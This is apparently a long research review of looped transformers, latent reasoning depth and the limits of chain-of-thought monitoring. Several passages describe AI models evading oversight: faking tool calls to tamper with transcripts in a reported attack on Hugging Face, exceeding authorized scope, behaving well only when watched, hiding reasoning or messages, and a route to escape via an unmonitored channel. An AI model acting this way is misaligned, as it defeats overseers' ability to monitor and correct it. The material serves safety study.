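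This argument is sound for a model at a given depth, but Greenblatt's objection is about changing the depth. Arike accepts both points. A developer who wants an ordinary transformer to be twice as deep has to run the extra layers throughout training, and can't add more when the model is in use. With a looped model, the developer can train entirely at a low loop count and hope that the model works at a higher one, either immediately or after brief fine-tuning. Arike therefore expects that if anyone builds a model with an unwritten depth of 10,000 operations, it will more likely be looped than ordinary.

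Experiments with open models show that the number of loops can work as an adjustable setting, but only if training prepares the model for it. Thinking Machines released a research version of Inkling 2 Mini with a variable loop count. Its score on a test of serial reasoning kept rising up to ten loops, twice as many as it had used in training. More loops also improved its scores on GraphWalks BFS and MRCR v2, which test work with long texts, but not on tests of factual knowledge. Ouro gets worse beyond the four loops it trained with, and Huginn gains little after a few dozen.

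Raising the loop count of a finished model may thus double its useful depth, bring no benefit or do harm, depending on how the developer trained it. OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra trained with a fixed count, or whether the limit that The Information described applies to training or only to deployment. If it applies only to deployment, Greenblatt's worry is justified. Raising the count would still require more computation and time per token, but a company under competitive pressure might accept that for better answers.

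*Recurrent KV cache sharing* has one result relevant to Greenblatt's second question. Astra outperformed all other models by roughly a factor of three on tests of serial calculation. Greater depth would explain this, but better training might too.

### Whether Astra invites deeper successors

Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried more about the example Astra sets than about Astra itself. They argued that if OpenAI makes looping normal, other companies will copy it and go further, until nobody can follow the models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote before Pachocki's reply that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". He noted that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, reading their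 chains of thought was one of the few ways to find out what had happened. Hashim reports that some researchers object to even small steps that might weaken monitoring, because they want a norm against trading monitoring for performance.

Whether companies use more loops depends partly on whether the benefits justify the extra computation. Arike had Anthropic's model Claude Fable summarize the research, and the summary shows no steady rise in loop counts. In small experiments, researchers have learned to train with more loops. In one, ordinary looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilized version trained with up to twelve. But among the larger models, the count has fallen from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie.

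The comparisons at equal compute also favored two loops at most. Developers therefore seem to have little reason to raise depth a hundredfold. The main reason to doubt this is that all these tests are far smaller than a frontier training run. A shortage of training text could also make higher loop counts more attractive. Arike considers it an open question whether hundreds of loops are practical, and would see Astra as the start of a race if they are.

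Thinking Machines and Z.ai both announced looped models within three months of the report on Astra. Thinking Machines' model uses three passes and Z.ai's uses two. ByteDance had published Ouro in 2025, and Nanbeige4.2-3B came out two months before the report, so OpenAI should not be credited with causing the technique's spread.

### How GLM-5.4 works

Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on November 23, 2026, in a post calling it the company's first "Loop Transformer". Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Z.ai's definition, in which a group of layers with shared weights runs several times and each pass refines the hidden states from the previous one. Z.ai argues that large software projects, mechanical design and long chains of reasoning need more computation per token rather than more stored knowledge.

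GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters. According to Maier's description of the diagram in Z.ai's post, the model has 78 layers and runs layers 27 to 54 twice and the rest once, for a total of 106 layer applications per token.

The 78 layers match those of GLM-5, the trained model Z.ai started from. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters per token. If each layer takes about the same amount of computation, the second pass raises the total to that of a model using about 54 billion parameters per token.

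Z.ai converted GLM-5 through continued training because looped models trained from scratch tend to fall behind ordinary ones with the same training budget. Conversion also saves most of the cost of pretraining for a company that already owns a model of GLM-5's size. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's 3-billion-parameter model did better when its developers trained the loop from scratch than when they converted a finished model. They were comparing two ways of making a looped model, while Z.ai compares looped models with ordinary ones.

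At first, the converted model's second pass overwrote the hidden states. Their values grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any in training. Z.ai added a gate that sets how much of each pass's update goes into the hidden state for each token. This is similar to the partial steps in InfiLoop, the puzzle solver. After training, the gate lets through only a small part of the first pass's update and all of the second's. On harder tokens, it lets through more of the first pass's update.

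The loop would also have enlarged the KV cache by 36%, from 78 layers of entries to 106, if each pass had stored its own. This matters because GLM-5.4 accepts texts of up to a million tokens. In Z.ai's design, the second pass reads the entries that the first pass stored and keeps its own for only the latest 128 tokens. ByteDance's Parallel Loop Transformer uses a similar method. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing the cache between passes, but the model got worse, so they released the version with separate caches. ByteDance had seen a similar loss until it added the window of separate entries for recent tokens.

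GLM-5.4 also reduces the computation used for attention. For each token, the base model selects a subset of earlier tokens to attend to, and the second pass reuses the first pass's selection. Z.ai reports that selecting again would make almost no difference. The company says that these measures and faster low-level code give speeds of up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 at peak load.

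The depth stays bounded because the second pass reads from the first, but not the other way round. According to Maier's description, the longest path that doesn't pass through written text is 106 layers, no matter how long the answer is.

### The evidence for GLM-5.4

Z.ai says that GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it has published no benchmark scores for it. The only controlled test used a smaller model with 30 billion parameters and the same architecture. Z.ai compared versions with and without the loop, both with written reasoning switched on. The scores are in percent:

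| Test | Unlooped | Looped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam subjects) | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 |

The looped version also used about 10% more total training compute. Running the loop throughout training would have added about 36%, if the 30B model repeats the same share of its layers and was trained on the same text. The loop was therefore probably active for only part of training, as in the conversion of GLM-5.

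The gain is largest in mathematics, which is consistent with the view that loops help with multi-step reasoning. But AIME25 has only 30 questions, so the gain is between three and four more correct answers. The model without the loop also solves only a fifth of the problems, while ByteDance measured 50.3% on the same competition for an Ouro model with less than a tenth as many parameters. A model that starts this low has more room to improve than a well-trained flagship, so the result is weak evidence of how much the loop adds at 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says it also validated the design at 1 and 4 billion parameters and at full size, but it doesn't give those results.

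A rough calculation suggests that the loop can't account for the headline claim. Schwethelm and colleagues estimated that a second pass makes the repeated layers worth 1.38 times their number. For GLM-5.4 this gives

50 + 28 × 1.38 ≈ 89

so the model would perform like one with 89 layers instead of 78, or about 850 billion parameters instead of 750 billion. Even if the second pass were as good as 28 new layers, the figure would be only about 1 trillion. The estimate comes from much smaller models and from average prediction error, which may understate gains in reasoning. Still, a model that matches others three or four times its size would owe most of that to better data and training, or to weaknesses in the models it is compared with.

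Maier found one result for the flagship, a chart in Z.ai's developer documentation. In comparisons with its predecessor, GLM-5.3, the new model won 51.1%, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Z.ai doesn't say what the tasks were, how many there were or who judged the results. The chart also compares two finished products, which may differ in much more than the loop.

Outsiders can't yet test the loop itself because Z.ai is withholding the weights until it finishes what it calls "necessary safety hardening". Willison could still use the model through a coding subscription. GLM-5.4 drew a pelican on a bicycle, Willison's usual informal test, about as well as GLM-5.3 did.

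GLM-5.4 still produces long written reasoning despite the loop. Z.ai reports that the model tends toward "marathon thinking", with extended reflection and self-correction that improve accuracy but make it slower and more expensive. In early coding tests that Maier cites from TechRepublic, it took about four times as long as a competing model at the highest effort setting. The 30B model's somewhat shorter answers don't carry over to every task.

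### From a fixed count to a variable one

Z.ai's next step is to let the loop count vary, so that harder tokens get more passes. Depth, now fixed at 106 layers, would then vary up to a limit set by the maximum number of passes chosen. With the current layout, each further pass adds 28 layer applications, so four passes would give 162 and ten would give 330.

The cache makes it awkward to vary the number of loops per token. A commentator called Grad, whom Arike quotes, considers such designs unreliable and rarely worthwhile because the model usually can't keep separate entries for each loop. If one token stops after the first loop and the next goes on to a third, the cache has no third-loop entries for the earlier token. GLM-5.4 already avoids most of this problem. Its second pass mainly reads entries from the first, which every token has, so only the short window would have gaps.

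Z.ai hasn't published a maximum loop count or a date. If it releases the weights as planned, Z.ai would no longer control the loop count, since anyone who runs the model could also change it. How much a user could gain from changing it would again depend on how the model was trained.

### What other developers have disclosed

Thinking Machines has been the most open. It released the weights of Inkling 2 Mini under a license that allows free use, together with the variable-loop model and its own monitoring experiments, so that researchers can compare different depths directly. But the model is not at the frontier. It has 26 billion parameters in total, small enough to fit on a laptop, and looping alone doesn't make it competitive with models that run in data centers. Artificial Analysis scores it at 20 on its Intelligence Index, against 28 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at maximum effort, and Luna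 costs less per task, at $0.15 against $0.59.

Google's closest equivalent is the depth figures that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published for the open Gemma 3 models, which don't loop. The figures don't cover Gemini, Google's commercial flagship. TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026) describes an outside reconstruction, which is speculative because Anthropic had released no technical paper on that model.

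Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance have published detailed research on loops or hidden-state feedback, but outsiders can't tell from a research paper what a company uses in its products. With open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi-K3, they can read the number of layers from the released files and calculate the depth. For closed models, they depend on statements like Pachocki's, which is why Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

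## How added depth changes reasoning that is not written down

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's layers, but they can test its no-CoT ability, which is what it can work out when it has to answer without written reasoning. If depth matters as much as safety researchers fear, deeper models should have more of this ability.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast*, express no-CoT ability as a length of time. Their benchmarks range from arithmetic to chess puzzles, and each problem has an estimate of how long it takes a person. The model has to answer at once, usually with a single token. A curve then relates its success rate, corrected for lucky guesses, to the human time t:

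success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer, and the time horizon h is the problem length at which the model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

Across 35 open-weight models, doubling the horizon took about 4.2 times as many parameters or 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, doubling the parameters would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.4, while doubling the layers would lengthen it by a factor of

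2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

Gould and colleagues acknowledge that the fit has confounders. Their data come from finished models, which differ in much more than depth. Deeper models are often newer, with better training data, so some of the gains attributed to added layers may have come from training. The fit also doesn't measure how much a second pass through the same layers helps.

Researchers who later gave 37 of the benchmarks to GPT-6 Astra found that many were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but b was only 0.28, so the curve was almost flat. On that curve, Astra would solve 80% of problems that take a person one minute and 35% of those that take 25 hours.

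To get a more plausible curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems that take 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that the data gave no reason to assume total failure on such problems, and would say only that the horizon is probably longer than 8 minutes.

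Nineteen minutes is about 6.2 times GPT-5.5's horizon, and the open-weight fit predicts the same increase from doubling the number of layers. The match is probably a coincidence, given how uncertain both horizons are, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.5's depth.

The gains were also very uneven. These are some of the scores without written reasoning, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
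|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Sudoku usually takes many steps that depend on one another, yet Astra hardly improved at it. The increase in depth may be too small to help there, but then it is less clear why the other scores rose so much.

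Both depth and room for parallel work limit Astra's no-CoT ability. When the researchers added 500 filler tokens to the prompt, giving it more room for parallel work, its score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 points.

### What pretraining contributes

The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect no-CoT ability and CoT controllability. No-CoT ability is how well a model reasons without writing out a chain of thought, and CoT controllability is how well it can shape its chain of thought when told to. Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved no-CoT ability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise controllability. Both measures are imperfect proxies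 for monitorability, but Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The formula for perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

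One reason to expect lower perplexity to bring more unwritten reasoning is that people often write down results without the working. If a textbook states that 17 × 23 = 391, a model can predict the answer reliably only by recalling it or by doing the multiplication within a forward pass, and pretraining rewards either.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT ability of the finished model. Developers improve perplexity deliberately, since predicting text is what pretraining is for. draganover therefore expects monitoring to get harder as pretraining improves, and asks all frontier developers to publish how their models' no-CoT horizons relate to perplexity, as OpenAI has done. However, no-CoT ability shows what a model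 *could* leave unwritten. A model with a long horizon may still write out most of its reasoning.

At equal training compute, looped models generally predict text no better than ordinary models that use the extra compute well, so loops would be little cause for concern if only perplexity mattered. But draganover argues that architectural improvements can further raise a model's ability to solve problems without a written chain of thought, and gives Astra's reported loop as an example.

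Small controlled experiments give this some support. In nested arithmetic tests by Ouro's developers, looping two layers worked much better than using twelve separate ones. In theory, a looped model can reproduce T steps of written reasoning with T loops. Researchers who trained small networks to infer a hidden rule and apply it several steps ahead also found that depth was crucial and that recurrence helped, though only up to a limit. But Schwethelm and colleagues found no reasoning advantage for looped language models beyond the variation between training runs. Loops clearly help on some tasks built around repeated steps, but the evidence that they help with general reasoning is much weaker.

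The findings on controllability are harder to reconcile. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. But the November study found that reinforcement learning can raise it. The effect of post-training may depend on what a model trains on as well as how much. Controllability concerns what a model writes, so it can change even if depth does not.

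The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make those models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to the institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. We would expect this if better pretraining were the main cause, but deeper architectures could also contribute.

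### Questions with several hops

A time horizon doesn't show how many steps a model takes, because a person may spend ten minutes on one difficult step or on fifty easy ones. Subramani tested this more directly with 24 prompts, most of them chains of facts in which each answer is needed to find the next. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered every prompt at least 20 times, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens. Subramani made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training.

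One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain airport is named. The questions differ in how they identify the airport, and each row adds a hop to the one above. Accuracies are in percent:

| The airport serves | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
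| the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| the same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| the same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

The drop from 62% to 20% probably reflects a limit on how many facts Astra can chain together rather than missing knowledge, because Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, but neither model ever solved a short cipher.

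According to Subramani, people who know the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra struggles with. Astra's estimated horizon is several times longer, so a single horizon evidently averages over very different skills.

Subramani suspects that looping explains Astra's advantage, even if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. A model may identify Belgrade too late in its layers to look up the city's airport, as with the birth date of Obama's wife, and a second pass through the layers gives it another chance.

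The explanation is plausible, but an ordinary model could also get better at such questions by storing useful facts in more than one layer. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing looped and unlooped models with similar training, and Subramani had only Astra and Sol.

### LatentMathBench

LatentMathBench tests longer chains of reasoning that don't depend on knowledge. In the original version, the prompt gives starting values for four variables, a to d, followed by a long random list of updates, such as "b = b - d". Each update is followed by a cue to track the new value, but the model is allowed to write only the final value of one variable. A model's horizon is the calculation length at which it answers correctly half the time.

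The benchmark was meant to test for the effect of cache sharing, which could in principle let a looped model carry the calculation forward from line to line. Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. None of the counted answers used reasoning tokens. Anthropic's software blocked the prompts, so there is no comparison with Claude Fable 5 or 5.1.

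The author then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, at least on long tests with a single variable. Multiplication and division make this easier because they make some results more likely than others. For example, dividing a number from 0 to 8 by 3 and dropping the remainder can only give 0, 1 or 2. A model that has lost track of everything before that step still has a one in three chance of guessing the result.

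To prevent this, the author wrote two harder variants. One uses only swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. These operations can produce any value, so guessing helps less. All the models scored lower, but Astra's horizon was still about three times that of the others. The author considers the single-variable version with XOR the best test of purely serial calculation, because the original also rewards parallel work.

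Astra's architecture can't be inferred even from the harder variants, because a step in the calculation need not take one layer of the model. Swapping a with b and then b with c amounts to a single rearrangement of the variables. A model could therefore merge swaps repeatedly in pairs, as programs do with Mamba's updates, and get through 64 of them in six rounds. Mixing XOR with addition makes such merging harder but doesn't rule it out when the numbers are small. Astra may have more layers, run them in a loop, pass results through a shared cache, or have learned better ways of combining steps, any of which would lengthen its horizon.

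The author concludes that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down. OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra's horizon is seven times as long. This mismatch looks smaller if ability rises steeply with depth, as the *Think Fast* fit suggests, but that fit measures ability in lines of arithmetic, while the horizon is measured in minutes of human work.

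The order of the steps may explain why Astra manages far fewer hops on Subramani's questions than on the benchmark. A commenter points out that the benchmark's prompt begins with the first calculation, so the model can start working while it is still processing the prompt. In Subramani's questions, the starting fact usually comes near the end, so most of the work has to wait. An ordinary transformer must still do each dependent step in a higher layer than the one before, but the benchmark's long prompt gives it many more positions to work in.

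### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's system card for Astra, its safety report on the model, found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because part of the card's evidence that Astra is aligned comes from monitoring.

A less monitorable model doesn't necessarily behave worse. OpenAI's launch post for Astra describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But if a model's reasoning is harder to read, it is harder to find out why it behaved well, and so whether it would behave well in situations the test didn't cover.

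OpenAI's staff attribute the loss of monitorability to Astra's greater general capability. On September 2, before the model's release, Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture, and that strengthening it was a central goal of OpenAI's research, according to IT之家's translation in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). This fits with Raschka's view that Astra's success comes mainly from better training methods and data.

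Redwood Research answers that the evidence fits greater depth just as well. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the two sides had been allies on this subject. Pachocki and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt both helped write the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called for developers to track and report monitorability.

The two explanations overlap. Greater depth could be part of what made Astra more capable, and a more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it down, whatever the source of its capability. Subramani objects that "more intelligent" isn't a mechanism, because something specific has to let the model retrieve and combine more facts in a forward pass. The objection is fair, but better pretraining could supply such a mechanism by teaching the model to use its existing layers more efficiently.

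The November study, on which Pachocki was a senior author, found that some architectural changes do improve no-CoT reasoning. That doesn't contradict the September statement, since architecture can matter in general without being the cause in Astra's case. But it means OpenAI can't dismiss architecture as irrelevant to monitoring.

Shorter reasoning may also be part of the cause. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced OpenAI's suite of monitorability tests, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Astra writes fewer tokens than Sol, so a monitor has less to read.

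If Astra does loop, OpenAI could find out how much of its unwritten reasoning depends on the loop by running it with different loop counts and measuring no-CoT ability and monitorability each time. Thinking Machines has done something similar on a small scale with its variable-loop version of Inkling 2 Mini. Without a comparable result for Astra, the public evidence can't separate the effects of depth from those of capability.

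### Decoding the states between loops

Researchers can inspect some of the computation that a looped model doesn't write out by applying the model's output step after each loop, as Blayney and colleagues did. This shows which token the model would have produced at that point.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) uses these early predictions to improve the final one. Its method, LoopCD, is a form of contrastive decoding, which in its usual form adjusts the score of each candidate token as follows:

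score = z_final + w × (z_final − z_early)

Here z_final and z_early are the token's scores after the last loop and an earlier one, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. If one token's score rises from 2.0 to 5.0 between the two loops and another's rises from 5.0 to 5.2, ordinary decoding would favor the second token. The adjustment with w = 0.5 favors the first, by 6.5 to 5.3, because the extra computation raised its score much more.

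The method needs no training. It raised the score of Ouro's 2.6B Thinking model on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 61.9% to 73.3%. A variant that contrasts hidden states instead of token scores raised Huginn's score on the programming test HumanEval from 22.6% to 31.7%. Across four families of looped models, the method matched or beat ordinary decoding at full depth with half the usual number of loops. The change between loops therefore contains information about the right answer that the last state alone doesn't fully express.

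Li and colleagues detected latent overthinking in puzzle solvers by examining the early states, which can show a complete draft of the solution. They also observed that errors from early loops tend to persist, because later loops have to work from the damaged state. The final grid alone would not show that a solution had been lost or in which loop an error began.

Early predictions are readable partly because of how these models were trained. Huginn's training used random loop counts, and Ouro's training loss covered every loop. If a model always trains with the same number of loops, and the loss covers only its last prediction, training does less to keep the intermediate states in a form that the output step can read.

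The decoded token is also only the model's current guess at the next word. For Subramani's airport question, it might show the wrong element after one loop and the right one after the next, without ever showing Belgrade or the inventor. Researchers would have to look for those intermediate answers elsewhere in the hidden state, for example with classifiers like those Blayney and colleagues trained. LOTUS comes closer to readable intermediate steps, but only because it was trained to predict a written token at every latent position.

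## Whether safety arguments can rest on a depth bound

Researchers can read only fragments of what a model computes between tokens. Many safety arguments therefore rely on a limit: if a model can't compute much there, it can't hide much there either. The argument has four premises:

1. To pursue a hidden goal, a model has to plan or search at length, which takes many steps that depend on one another.
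2. The computation for a single token supplies only a few such steps.
3. Any longer chain of steps has to pass through text that people can read.
4. Developers will keep building models that work this way.

If all four hold, someone who reads the chain of thought will see at least part of any dangerous plan.

Korbak and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in July 2025, in a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations. They wrote that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can normally understand what it writes there. They also warned that new architectures, among other changes, could remove this advantage. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the limit measurable as opaque serial depth.

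Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between what a model must write down and what it writes down out of habit. Models that cheat on a task have often written phrases like "Let's hack", though they may not have needed to. A depth bound does not guarantee such habits, which further training could remove. It is unclear how much of monitoring's past success came from habit rather than need.

A depth bound would limit learned search. A model might learn during training to search for plans internally, by proposing actions, predicting their results and comparing them. The fear is that it would search for ways to reach a goal its developers never intended. Within one forward pass, such a search could compare many options side by side but couldn't follow any of them far. If predicting the result of one action takes ten layers, a 100-layer model could look at most ten actions ahead before it had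 to output a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

### How much planning a harmful action takes

Sheffield and colleagues give examples of harmful projects that seem to need long chains of reasoning. A model might set up an unauthorized copy of itself inside the company, or perform well in training to gain power later. It could consider many strategies in parallel, but it would eventually have to pick one and work through that strategy's problems one after another.

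Other harmful actions need much less reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues expect more such cases as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent that already has full access to a company's servers can do great damage with one short command.

A model's planning may also have happened during training. Redwood Research's measure leaves out training because training isn't part of the system that answers questions. But training can involve millions of updates, which could store a habit such as behaving well when watched. The model then wouldn't have to search for that strategy each time it used it. Sheffield and colleagues raise a related problem with distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A shallow model might learn skills from a deep one that it couldn't have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

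After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, some researchers changed their view of how much hidden reasoning a model needs to escape oversight. The OpenAI models involved tampered with their own transcripts by faking tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Arike argues that a model trying to escape oversight only has to find a way to fake its tool calls, and can then do the rest of its thinking inside calls that the monitor doesn't see, rather than working out its whole plan in one pass. The relevant depth for safety is therefore the depth needed to open the first unmonitored channel, which may be far less than the depth needed for the full plan.

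Arike guesses that a model with twice GPT-4's depth couldn't devise a robust way to fake tool calls, but that one with 10 or 20 times the depth might. Arike also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. Yudelson extrapolated from tests of models working without written reasoning, and repeated layers would probably add less than new ones. Neither estimate is firm enough to set a limit, but both are far below the thousandfold increase in depth that hidden-state feedback could bring.

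### A hundred thousand operations or a hundred layers

Fabien Roger proposed a generous limit in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. Roger defines an AI system as having "text bottlenecks" if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations in its answer passes through a format made up mostly of words or pieces of words. In GPT-3, each of Roger's operations corresponds to about 21 of Redwood Research's gates, so the limit is roughly 2.1 million gates.

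The limit separates the designs in this field clearly. The table counts four operations per layer, as Roger does:

| Design | Longest unwritten path | Passes 100,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about 400 operations | never |
| GLM-5.4, with its loop | about 420 operations | never |
| Coconut-style latent steps in a model of GPT-3's size | about 400 per step | after 250 steps |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | about 190 per token | after about 520 tokens |
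| Huginn with ten loops and five cache slots | about 80 per token | after 1,250 tokens |

An ordinary looped model would have to run all of GPT-3's layers 250 times per token to reach the limit, but designs that carry results from token to token pass it within a page or two of text.

However, a system can stay under 100,000 operations and still do a lot of unwritten thinking. Roger notes that if a neuron takes a millisecond to respond, the human brain can do 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds. A person can decide to lie, and work out a passable lie, in less time than that. Roger meant the number to settle a forecasting question and didn't propose it as a safe level. The question was whether the first AI systems to speed up AI progress thirtyfold would think mainly in text, and the answer affects which safety research is worth doing.

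Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute considers limits of this size almost worthless for safety. He asked experts in circuit complexity about the argument from bounded depth, and their shared view, as Arike quotes it, was that for a bound to help much, "you have to bound it *very low*". Irving calls a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". Arike assumes this means hundreds of layers, since ordinary models already exceed a hundred operations. On that reading, GPT-3, with 96 layers, is just below the range Irving rejects, and GLM-5.4, with 106, is inside it.

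The mathematics supports Irving. The result that planning is too hard for shallow circuits covers depths up to any fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input size. For a million inputs, that logarithm is about 20, while one pass through even a small model can be thousands of gates deep. So the result can't show that a particular plan is too long for a particular model.

Test results support the same conclusion. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models it had tested reached at most 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes requires more than a "few steps", even if the model's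 steps differ from the student's.

Roger's threshold therefore helps identify when a model has left the current kind of architecture, but it doesn't show that a model below it is safe. Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do between tokens. The conclusion of *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires tests showing that a model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

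### When text counts as readable

Long chains of reasoning in an ordinary transformer have to pass through tokens, but this doesn't guarantee that people can read them. Redwood Research's rule is based on whether the tokens originate in human text or similar media, not on how clear they are. It also forbids training that backpropagates through the tokens, because the resulting small adjustments could give them meanings that no person would recognize.

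Sheffield and colleagues apply the rule to a series of hard cases:

| Design | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A chain of thought that has become garbled during training | readable |
| A model trained to do several written steps in one pass | readable |
| Text diffusion that passes only tokens from step to step | readable |
| Text diffusion that also passes hidden vectors, as in DiffusionGemma | opaque |
| A weighted average of several tokens, fed back as input | opaque |
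| Text trained to encode another model's hidden states | opaque |
| Memories stored as hidden states | opaque |
| Changes to the weights while the model works on an answer | opaque |
| Ordinary training between answers | not counted |

Treating text that encodes hidden states as hidden-state feedback closes a loophole. Natural language autoencoders translate a model's hidden states into text and back, so a developer could put one between every two forward passes and claim that all the reasoning goes through words. If the text is long enough to restore the hidden state almost perfectly, the system works just like hidden-state feedback, and the words need not describe the reasoning. The developer could also remove the translation step later to save time.

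Text diffusion is a less clear case. A diffusion model writes a whole passage at once and revises it over several steps. If only tokens pass from one step to the next, the model has low opaque depth, yet Sheffield and colleagues expect its drafts to be much harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. They considered a stricter rule that would allow only a few tokens per step, but left it out because they didn't expect it to matter much at present.

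Garbled text is the most serious exception. Sheffield and colleagues accept it because doing so lets companies work out a model's depth before training, and because they expect a chain of thought to be easier to keep readable if the architecture stays shallow.

One remedy is to require legible text, but this would push developers to train the chain of thought to look like clean English. The model might then write tidy sentences that have little to do with how it reaches its answers. A second model could instead reword the reasoning at each step. If the first model still performs as well, it probably isn't relying on meanings hidden in the exact wording. Rewording every step would take a lot of compute, because the software would have to recompute the KV cache each time, so this would work better as an occasional test than in daily use. It also can't be done before training.

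Korbak and colleagues point out that a model might write down clear, harmless reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its hidden states. In the UK AI Security Institute's December tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to. They still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网科技 reports. Long tasks therefore still give monitors some advantage, but these tests used explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures on how often models omit content this way in ordinary use.

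Depth also doesn't account for hidden communication between models. If many agents exchange hidden states instead of messages, the longest path may grow only a little while the total unreadable computation becomes very large. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking that total separately, as the largest number of operations in any group of models that don't communicate through text.

### A flat trend and a sudden choice

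The record so far supports the premise that developers will keep depth low. According to Redwood Research, no open model with a written chain of thought was more than 17,000 gates deep as of September 10, 2026. That is less than a hundredth of Roger's limit. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice that depth.

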